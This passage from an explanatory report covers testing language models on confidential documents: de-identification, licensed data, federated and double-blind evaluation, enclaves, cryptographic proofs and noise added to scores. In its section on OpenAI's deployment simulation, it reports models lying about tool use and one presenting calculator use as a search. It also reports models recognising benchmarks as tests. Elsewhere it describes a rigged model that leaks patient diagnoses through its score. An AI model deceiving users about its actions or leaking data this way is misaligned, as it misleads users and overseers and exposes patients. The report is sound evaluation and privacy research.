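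A program that removes too much causes more damage. The general name-finder in the Texas study made 7,832 wrong removals in 100 notes because it mistook medicines, diagnoses and body parts for identifiers. DeepSeek V3.2 made 2,264. Better instructions can prevent many of these errors. Adding examples of what to keep raised the share of gpt-oss-120b's removals that were correct from 20% to 92%.

De-identification can also make a test too easy. Palacios and colleagues argue that hospital abbreviations, building names and clinic codes count as identifiers under the last item on the Safe Harbor list, but models often misinterpret these same local terms. If a hospital calls its Park East ward "PE" and removes the abbreviation before the test, a model can no longer misread it as "pulmonary embolism". A model could therefore score higher or lower on de-identified notes than on the originals, and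 the hospital can find out which only by testing some notes in both forms.

US law allows a compromise called a limited data set. The hospital removes names, contact details and record numbers but can keep dates, towns and zip codes. The data set still counts as protected health information, so the hospital may share it only for research, public health or its own operations, and only with a recipient who signs an agreement not to identify or contact the patients.

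### Access under an agreement

MIMIC's records are de-identified, but researchers must still sign a data use agreement to get them from PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data. According to MIMIC's instructions, they first take a course on research with human subjects and apply to become credentialed users. A student has to name a supervisor as a reference and describe the research in at least 20 words, according to a handout for a course at MIT (2025).

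PhysioNet's licence forbids users to share the data with anyone else or use it for anything but scientific research. Users who find a detail that might identify someone must report its location to PhysioNet, in case the de-identification missed it. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) says researchers should treat any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as sensitive and share it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement. This presumably includes synthetic notes from a generator trained on MIMIC.

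The ban on sharing makes it difficult to test commercial models, which usually run on the provider's computers. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API, but suggested Microsoft's Azure version if the researcher opted out of human review. The current notice, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), doesn't recommend a particular service, but strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own computers. It repeats that the agreement prohibits sending data to third parties, but gives conditions for using a cloud service: the provider must not keep the data, train on it or let staff read it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertised as "zero data retention" may not qualify, because of internal logging or temporary copies. Researchers have to judge this themselves,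 since PhysioNet can't check providers' practices either.

The Avocado emails have similar restrictions. The researcher's organisation signs a licence with the Linguistic Data Consortium, and each researcher signs a separate agreement. These agreements are hard to enforce. MIMIC's owners, for example, could not easily find out whether a user had pasted notes into a chatbot that trains on conversations.

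The main drawback of licensed collections is that there are very few. A hospital in Ohio may learn little from a test on intensive-care records from Boston about how well a model would handle its own notes.

### Taking the model to the documents

A hospital or company can also run the test on its own systems and release only the scores, which lets it use its original documents, complete with names, dates and local abbreviations. Wenz and colleagues argue that companies have to test models this way because public results don't carry over to their databases. But the tools for building a private test can also expose the data. BenchPress, which Wenz and colleagues built to turn database logs into test questions, stores uploaded logs on a server and sends queries to a language model. A company with sensitive logs should install its own copy instead of using the public website, and connect it to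 a model it trusts.

If several hospitals run the same test, researchers can compare or combine the results without collecting the records in one place. This is federated evaluation. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe an open platform for it. Its largest trial in the paper was the FeTS challenge, in which 32 sites on six continents tested 41 models that mark the outline of brain tumours on scans. A test on MedPerf works as follows:

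1. A committee defines the task. It supplies one program that prepares the data, one that calculates the scores, and a reference model. Each comes in a container, a package with everything the program needs to run.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation program on its own records and registers the prepared set with a central server. The records themselves stay at the hospital.
3. Developers submit their models, also in containers, and an administrator approves which models will run on which data.
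4. Each hospital downloads the models and runs them. This step needs no internet connection, so staff can check exactly what the test has produced before anything leaves the building.
5. The hospital sends back the scores, and the organisers combine them.

How they combine the scores can change the result considerably. Suppose a model is right on 80% of 500 documents at one hospital, 60% of 100 at a second and 50% of 50 at a third. With $n_k$ documents and a score of $s_k$ at hospital $k$, the two usual averages are

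$$\frac{\sum_k n_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k} = \frac{400+60+25}{650} \approx 74.6\%, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_k s_k = \frac{80+60+50}{3} \approx 63.3\%.$$

The average over documents mostly reflects the largest hospital. The average over hospitals is more useful to a fourth hospital deciding whether to buy the model, although that hospital should pay at least as much attention to the range from 50% to 80%.

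The third hospital's 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and small samples like this are common because experts have to label the documents at every site. Differences in labelling are harder to fix, because the preparation program can standardize the format of the records but not how each hospital's coders label similar cases. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compares MedPerf with other platforms and finds that MedPerf only partly solves the problem of making data consistent across sites.

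MedPerf users also reported thin documentation, minimal error logs and too little information about each dataset, though Karargyris and colleagues say they have since rewritten the documentation. All the early uses were in radiology and surgery. The platform can handle text, but the paper doesn't report a test on clinical notes.

Outsiders can't check a score when the documents are secret. If a company reports that a model scored 85% on its contracts, readers have to trust that it chose the contracts fairly and marked the answers correctly. This is a particular problem when the company also sells the model.

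Federated evaluation requires developers to hand over their models, which the providers of the leading closed models won't do. MedPerf can work with models available only through an online service, but this sends the records to the provider, which federated evaluation was meant to avoid. In practice, hospitals rely on contracts, as Texas Children's did. A hospital that wants more protection than a contract gives might use a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read.

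### Providers' tests on users' conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published methods for studying users' conversations without having staff read them.

Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is Anthropic's system for finding out how people use its models. A model first notes the topic of each conversation, under instructions to leave out private details. A program then groups similar conversations and discards groups with too few users. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another model deletes any group whose summary contains private information. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group in the final output contained private information.

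Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply a formal guarantee such as differential privacy to free-text summaries, so the protection depends on every layer working well enough. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that the layers do. In *CLIOPATRA*, they recovered medical details from artificial chats in a local copy of the system. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, and described further protections it was exploring.

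Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In August 2026 it reported on a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of its usage data. According to Anthropic, Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 chatbot conversations, and the AI evaluator METR studied about 250,000 conversations with the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic paid for the analyses and manually reviewed every output before sharing it.

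Clio can show that many users ask for help with legal letters, but not whether the answers were right. OpenAI's method comes closer to a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and automatically removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. They used the results to predict how the new model would behave, then compared the predictions with its behaviour in real use after release.

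According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Simulating deployment had little advantage overall, since it was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. However, it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half.

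Another benefit of real conversations is that models seldom mistake them for tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% for conventional benchmarks.

Neither method reveals much about confidential documents. Clio's published results and the 2026 pilot both exclude business customers. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface, temporary chats and every conversation with an attached file. Neither dataset would include discharge summaries that a hospital sent through a business contract, or a tenancy agreement that someone uploaded as a PDF. These exclusions protect customers, but they leave mainly the text that individuals type or paste into ordinary chats. Neither company appears to have published accuracy figures for any type of confidential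 document.

A provider could produce such figures, but it would need to know which answers were wrong. Users sometimes reveal this by complaining or correcting the model. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes using reasoning models to find unknown kinds of misbehaviour from how users respond. This method would miss any mistake the user didn't notice, which is a serious weakness with long documents.

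#### Consent and independence

OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled from users who had opted in to a similar setting. But a confidential document is usually about someone other than the user. If a doctor pastes in a referral letter, the patient hasn't agreed to the provider's terms, even if the doctor has, and probably doesn't know the letter was shared. Automatically removing identifiers helps, but it has the same limits as in hospitals. Users may also not realise that privacy protections differ by purpose. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that a separate version of Clio, used for safety work, can link its results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see them.

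Outsiders can't repeat these tests, because the conversations are private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to the release of their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data. They were much worse for misbehaviour connected with long tasks and tools. Outside researchers can therefore run a rough version of the test, but only OpenAI could measure its error by comparing the predictions with its private data. People who agree to have their chats published are also less likely to include confidential documents.

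### A protocol for one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to choose among three models for listing every medicine that doctors started, stopped or changed during a patient's stay. It plans to test them on 500 discharge summaries. Before drawing the sample, it writes down the exact model versions, the scoring rule and the comparisons it will make, and gets approval from its ethics board. US privacy rules bar the use of an entire medical record unless someone specifically justifies it, so the models receive only the summaries.

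#### Sampling

The hospital lists all summaries written after the three models' training data ended, keeps one per patient, and shuffles them. It records the seed, the number that determines the shuffle, so that an auditor can reproduce the order. The first 500 summaries are the test set. Staff develop the prompt on the next 50, because adjusting it on the test summaries would make the scores too high.

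A ward with 2% of the hospital's discharges will supply only about ten summaries. If the hospital particularly cares about this ward, it should draw extra summaries from it and report them separately.

The hospital gives all three models the same prompt and the original text, either on its own computers or under a contract that bars the provider from keeping the text or training on it. It also tests them on de-identified copies of 100 summaries. If the scores on the two versions are close, the hospital can be more confident in published results on de-identified notes.

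#### A public control

For comparison, the hospital collects 250 published case reports that describe medication changes, all newer than the models' training data. It matches them to the summaries on length and number of medicines, and the same staff prepare the reference answers for both. A few doctors also attempt the task on a sample of each.

#### Blinded scoring

Two pharmacists separately list the changes in each document before seeing any model's answer, and a third settles their disagreements. At five minutes per document, the first two need about 125 hours in total for all 750. A program then puts the models' answers into the same layout, removes the models' names and shuffles the order. Two other pharmacists mark the answers. An answer is right only if it lists every change and nothing else.

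A model may find a change that both pharmacists missed, just as the models in Texas found identifiers that the annotators had missed. The third pharmacist therefore reviews every answer from any model that differs from the reference, and rechecks 50 documents on which the pharmacists and models all agreed. If the hospital reviewed only one model's differing answers, the corrected reference would favour that model.

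#### Reading the results

Suppose these are the results, with 95% margins of error for the gap:

| Model | Discharge summaries | Case reports | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 90% | 8 ± 5 |
| B | 78% | 84% | 6 ± 6 |
| C | 68% | 80% | 12 ± 6 |

Model C is clearly the worst. To compare A and B, the hospital counts the summaries on which only one of them was right. Say that A alone was right on $b = 50$ and B alone on $c = 30$. With $n = 500$ summaries, the difference and its margin of error are

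$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 4.0 \pm 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

If the hospital had tested A and B on different summaries, the margin of error would have been about 5 points. Using the same summaries for both narrows it, because a hard summary lowers both scores.

Model A appears slightly better, but the hospital is making three comparisons, which increases the chance that one looks significant by luck. After the usual correction, the difference between A and B is no longer significant. If B is much cheaper, the hospital could reasonably choose B. Otherwise, it could test both on more summaries.

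All three models did worse on the summaries than on the case reports, though B's gap may be close to zero. This test can't identify the cause, but the hospital doesn't need to know it to choose a model.

#### Rules for release

The hospital commits before the test to publishing its protocol, the prompt, the model versions and all the scores, and no vendor may withdraw after seeing its result. The hospital doesn't publish the summaries or quote the models' answers, which can repeat a patient's details.

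It also gives no results for groups of fewer than 20 patients and avoids publishing small revisions. If one version of the report counted 32 patients with HIV and the next counted 31 after a named patient left the study, readers could work out that patient's diagnosis.

The sample list, the reference answers and the models' outputs stay on the hospital's systems. An outside auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can then rerun part of the test on site and confirm the scores. The hospital can use the same summaries to test next year's models, as long as no provider has kept a copy.

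## Testing when model and documents must both stay secret

Some hospitals and law firms will not send their documents to an AI developer under any contract. The developer will not hand over a closed model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copied them would have the product. This refusal also rules out federated evaluation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights so that it could keep its test secret. Regulators and other buyers also want a score they can trust without seeing the model or the documents.

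*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source platform from Microsoft Research India that offers five ways to run such a test. The table also lists a sixth, zero-knowledge proofs.

| Arrangement | Who sees the documents | Who sees the weights | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | Owner and developer | Developer | The developer, to keep the documents out of training |
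| Downloadable model on the owner's computers | Owner | Anyone | The owner, to run and mark the test properly |
| Trusted third party | Owner and third party | Developer and third party | The third party |
| Secure enclave | Owner | Developer | The chip maker, the software and whoever can touch the machine |
| Multiparty computation | Owner | Developer | Each other, to follow the procedure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Owner and whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | The cryptography, for the calculation only |

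Testing a model through its developer's online service exposes the documents to the developer, and a downloadable model's weights are not secret. The other arrangements try to hide the weights, the documents or both from someone who would otherwise see them.

### A trusted third party

The simplest solution is to have an independent laboratory run the test. The developer sends it the model, the hospital sends it the documents and reference answers, and the laboratory publishes the score and deletes what it received. The model runs at full speed, and the laboratory's staff can look into odd results. But a single break-in or dishonest employee could expose both the model and the documents, and a developer that won't give its weights to a hospital may not give them to a laboratory either.

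### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can take the laboratory's place. It encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the machine's operator cannot read it. It also provides attestation, which is cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Trask and colleagues describe a test that works roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the owner of the documents agree on a test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave. That party can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
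2. As the software loads, the processor calculates a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The signed report includes a random number that the party has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
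4. The developer uploads the weights and the owner uploads the documents, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. Both parties approve the code. The enclave runs it, sends the score to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

A matching hash is useful only if the parties know what the software does. Ideally, they can read the source code and rebuild it themselves to get the same hash. This is a problem when some of the developer's code is also secret, because that code could copy the documents out of the enclave. The proposed solution is to restrict the secret code to an approved list of functions, such as arithmetic, that can't send data anywhere.

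#### Trials

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for these tests, first tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as a small pilot that used the old public model GPT-2 in place of a secret model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret documents. The pilot took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time setting up and approving the computation.

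Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets in August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

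Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Making Gemini run entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect or restrict all the code. Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build requires private signing keys. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own service signed and verified the enclave's attestation. The setup protected well against accidental leaks, but an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust it to some extent.

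The prompts tested whether the model would produce harmful content, so the trial provides no evidence about confidential documents. The technical report gives neither the scores nor the running time. The closest medical example is MedPerf, a federated platform for medical AI that has run encrypted imaging models in the same Google service. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

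#### Speed and size

Recent graphics processors (GPUs) run language models almost as fast inside an enclave as outside one. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on passages of 100 tokens. Each passage took 0.0535 seconds in an enclave and 0.0530 seconds without one, a difference of about 1%.

Enclaves without a GPU are much slower. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave, where it produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. The cost ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. Accuracy on MMLU, the public multiple-choice test, was 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU, mainly because of the compression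 and a shorter limit on the model's input.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave also signs a record after the test that links the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset, and adds this record to a public log. Users can later check that the model answering their questions has the same hash, so a developer can't pass off a different model as the tested one.

Model size is still a limit. The Gemini trial used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models need many GPUs. Trask and colleagues name using multiple GPUs as the next step. Google does not disclose the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it is a small model by the standards of late 2026.

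#### Known weaknesses

Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a device between a server's memory and its socket. Both work because current enclaves always encrypt identical data at the same memory address in the same way. Fixing this requires new hardware. Guards at a data centre make it hard for outsiders to fit such a device, but they don't stop the data centre's operator. A hospital that distrusts the developer should therefore avoid using a machine in the developer's own cloud.

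*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An attacker could use that secret to derive the keys that sign attestations, and then forge attestations.

A flaw in the software can also leak the documents, even when the enclave itself works perfectly. Attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026).

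### Secure multiparty computation

Secure multiparty computation needs no special hardware. The parties split every secret number into random-looking shares and calculate with the shares. To split the number 6, for example, a hospital might keep 1,204 and send the developer −1,198. Neither share reveals the 6, but they add up to it. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large fixed number, so that every share is equally likely.)

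To add two secret numbers, each party simply adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, and a language model consists largely of multiplications. A common method uses random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c = ab$, which the parties hold only as shares. To multiply a number $x$ from a document by a weight $w$, they reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = w - b$, and use

$$xw = c + db + ea + de.$$

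If $x = 6$, $w = 7$, $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, both parties see that $d = 4$ and $e = 4$, but they can't work out $x$ or $w$ without knowing $a$ or $b$. The formula gives $6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42$. Each party applies it to its own shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$ and gets a share of 42, with only one of them adding the $de$ term. They repeat this for every multiplication and combine their shares only at the end, to reveal the score.

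The messages between the parties make this slow. Rajore and colleagues tested it on two machines connected at 24 gigabits per second. Llama 2 7B took 12.3 seconds per 100-token passage, about 230 times as long as without protection. Airavata, a Hindi model, took almost the same time, but this was about 1,460 times as long as without protection because the unprotected model ran faster. Each Llama passage required about 39 gigabytes of messages. Sending them over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second would take more than five minutes, and a discharge summary can be many times longer than 100 tokens.

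Larger models are not yet practical. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use this method, calculation on encrypted data, or both. The largest model any of them handled had 13 billion parameters. For a model with 70 billion, they project minutes to hours of computing per token. They also found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems was directly comparable, so claims that one is faster than another need careful checking.

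The cryptography still requires some trust. The fastest systems rely on both parties following the procedure honestly, and the developer has to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights. Many systems also replace some of the model's operations with simpler approximations, which could change its answers. The developer could also enter the weights of a better model than the one it sells, because the basic method doesn't check which model the shares came from.

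### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, use such proofs to support a developer's claim about its model's score:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on each test item and generates a proof that a model with this hash gave this answer.
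3. It combines these into a single proof of the score, which can keep the individual answers private.
4. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. A user who later suspects a switch can ask the developer to prove that an answer came from a model with the same hash.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide both the model's weights and the documents from the public. But whoever generates the proof has to run the model on the documents, so if the developer generates it, the developer sees them all. These proofs therefore suit a hospital that is willing to send its notes to the developer under a contract and needs to convince outsiders that the score is genuine.

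Proofs have become far cheaper since 2024, though the times below come from different machines:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to generate a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |

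The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports the results for Sable and describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. At one proof per document, 40 tests of 500 documents each would produce that many proofs.

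FlashProve does hide the weights, and its model is the largest in any of these tests. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that generating a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally needs to read the text. The 1,024-token limit is a more serious obstacle for clinical notes, because the discharge notes in Jiang and colleagues' readmission data averaged about 1,000 words and many would not fit. By default, each proof also covers only one token of the model's answer.

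These systems prove results for a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals and their results can vary slightly between machines. In Solberg's tests, the original and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token only 86.3% of the time. The effect on test scores may still be small, since the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU.

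Song proposes to check the served model itself by proving randomly chosen parts of its calculation. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. That may be enough to catch a developer that swaps in a much cheaper model, but it is a weak guarantee for an exact score.

### What a published score can reveal

Even if the test itself leaks nothing, its score can reveal what is in the documents. Suppose a developer submits a model rigged to answer correctly only when a discharge summary names a certain patient and mentions HIV, and to leave every other answer blank. If the test has 500 summaries, a score of 0.2% shows that there is one such summary, so the developer learns the patient's diagnosis without seeing any document. A score of 0 suggests that there is no such summary.

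The hospital can prevent this with differential privacy, the mathematical limit on any one record's influence, by adding random noise to the score. Replacing one of the 500 summaries changes accuracy by at most $1/500 = 0.002$. The usual choice is Laplace noise, which is most often close to zero and has an average size equal to its scale,

$$b = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon} = \frac{0.002}{1} = 0.002,$$

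where $\Delta$ is the largest change that one record can cause and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy setting, here 1. The noise is typically about 0.2 percentage points, so the developer can no longer reliably distinguish 0 from 0.2%.

For a single score, this protection costs almost nothing. If a model's accuracy is 80%, the sampling error on 500 documents is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

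or nine times the scale of the noise.

The noise quickly becomes a problem as the hospital publishes more scores. If it publishes 100 scores from the same summaries with the same total protection, each score gets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, and the noise scale rises to 0.2. The scores are then useless, because nearly one in five would come out above 100% for a model whose real accuracy is 80%. Other kinds of noise would distort the scores less if the hospital accepts a tiny chance of a larger leak, but the noise would still be several times the sampling error.

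Releasing even a few scores can make a close comparison inconclusive. In the protocol with three models, A led B by 4.0 points with a margin of error of 3.5. Splitting an $\varepsilon$ of 1 across the three scores would widen the margin to about 4.2, so the lead would no longer be significant.

The score needs more noise when a patient has several documents. If one patient wrote or appears in five of the 500 summaries, that patient can change the accuracy by 0.01, so the noise scale for a single score rises from 0.002 to 0.01. The protocol avoids this by taking only one summary per patient.

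Someone also has to count the releases, because a developer who could repeat the test a thousand times with fresh noise could average most of the noise away. The enclaves in OpenMined's trials shut down after each test, so the hospital would have to keep the count elsewhere and refuse further tests once it had used up its total $\varepsilon$.

### What outsiders can no longer check

None of these methods shows that the test is any good. South and colleagues describe results on a private benchmark as "information-free in a vacuum". OpenAI's staff were able to find that many programming benchmark tasks were faulty because they could read the tasks. A developer that receives only a score from an enclave can't tell whether its model misread the notes or the reference answers were wrong. It also can't dispute a label, and it learns little about how to improve the model.

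Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an auditor inspect a random sample. Before the audit, the owner publishes a cryptographic commitment to each document and its reference answer, which works like a locked box whose contents nobody can change. The auditor picks 100 boxes, and the owner opens them. If 5% of all the items are faulty, the chance that all 100 look sound is about

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006.$$

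The enclave can then check that the test uses the same committed documents. But experts often find errors in benchmarks, so a perfect sample is unlikely. It would be more useful for the auditor to estimate the share of faulty items and publish it with the score. The auditor also sees 100 confidential documents, so the owner needs permission to show them.

Commitments don't show whether the documents are typical of their genre. A hospital could leave out its longest and messiest notes before committing to the test set. South and colleagues suggest publishing separate proofs of facts about a secret dataset. A proof of the average length might reveal that a test contains only short notes, but it couldn't show which notes the hospital left out. An auditor would need the hospital's full list of documents to check how it drew the sample.

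For most hospitals choosing a model, a contract that bars the developer from keeping the documents is still more practical than an enclave. The hospital can read every answer and avoids most of the code review. An enclave is more useful when a leak would ruin an expensive test or when the owner has strong reasons to distrust the developer. Even then, the parties have to agree on the terms and approve the code, which Trask and colleagues now consider a bigger obstacle than computing speed.
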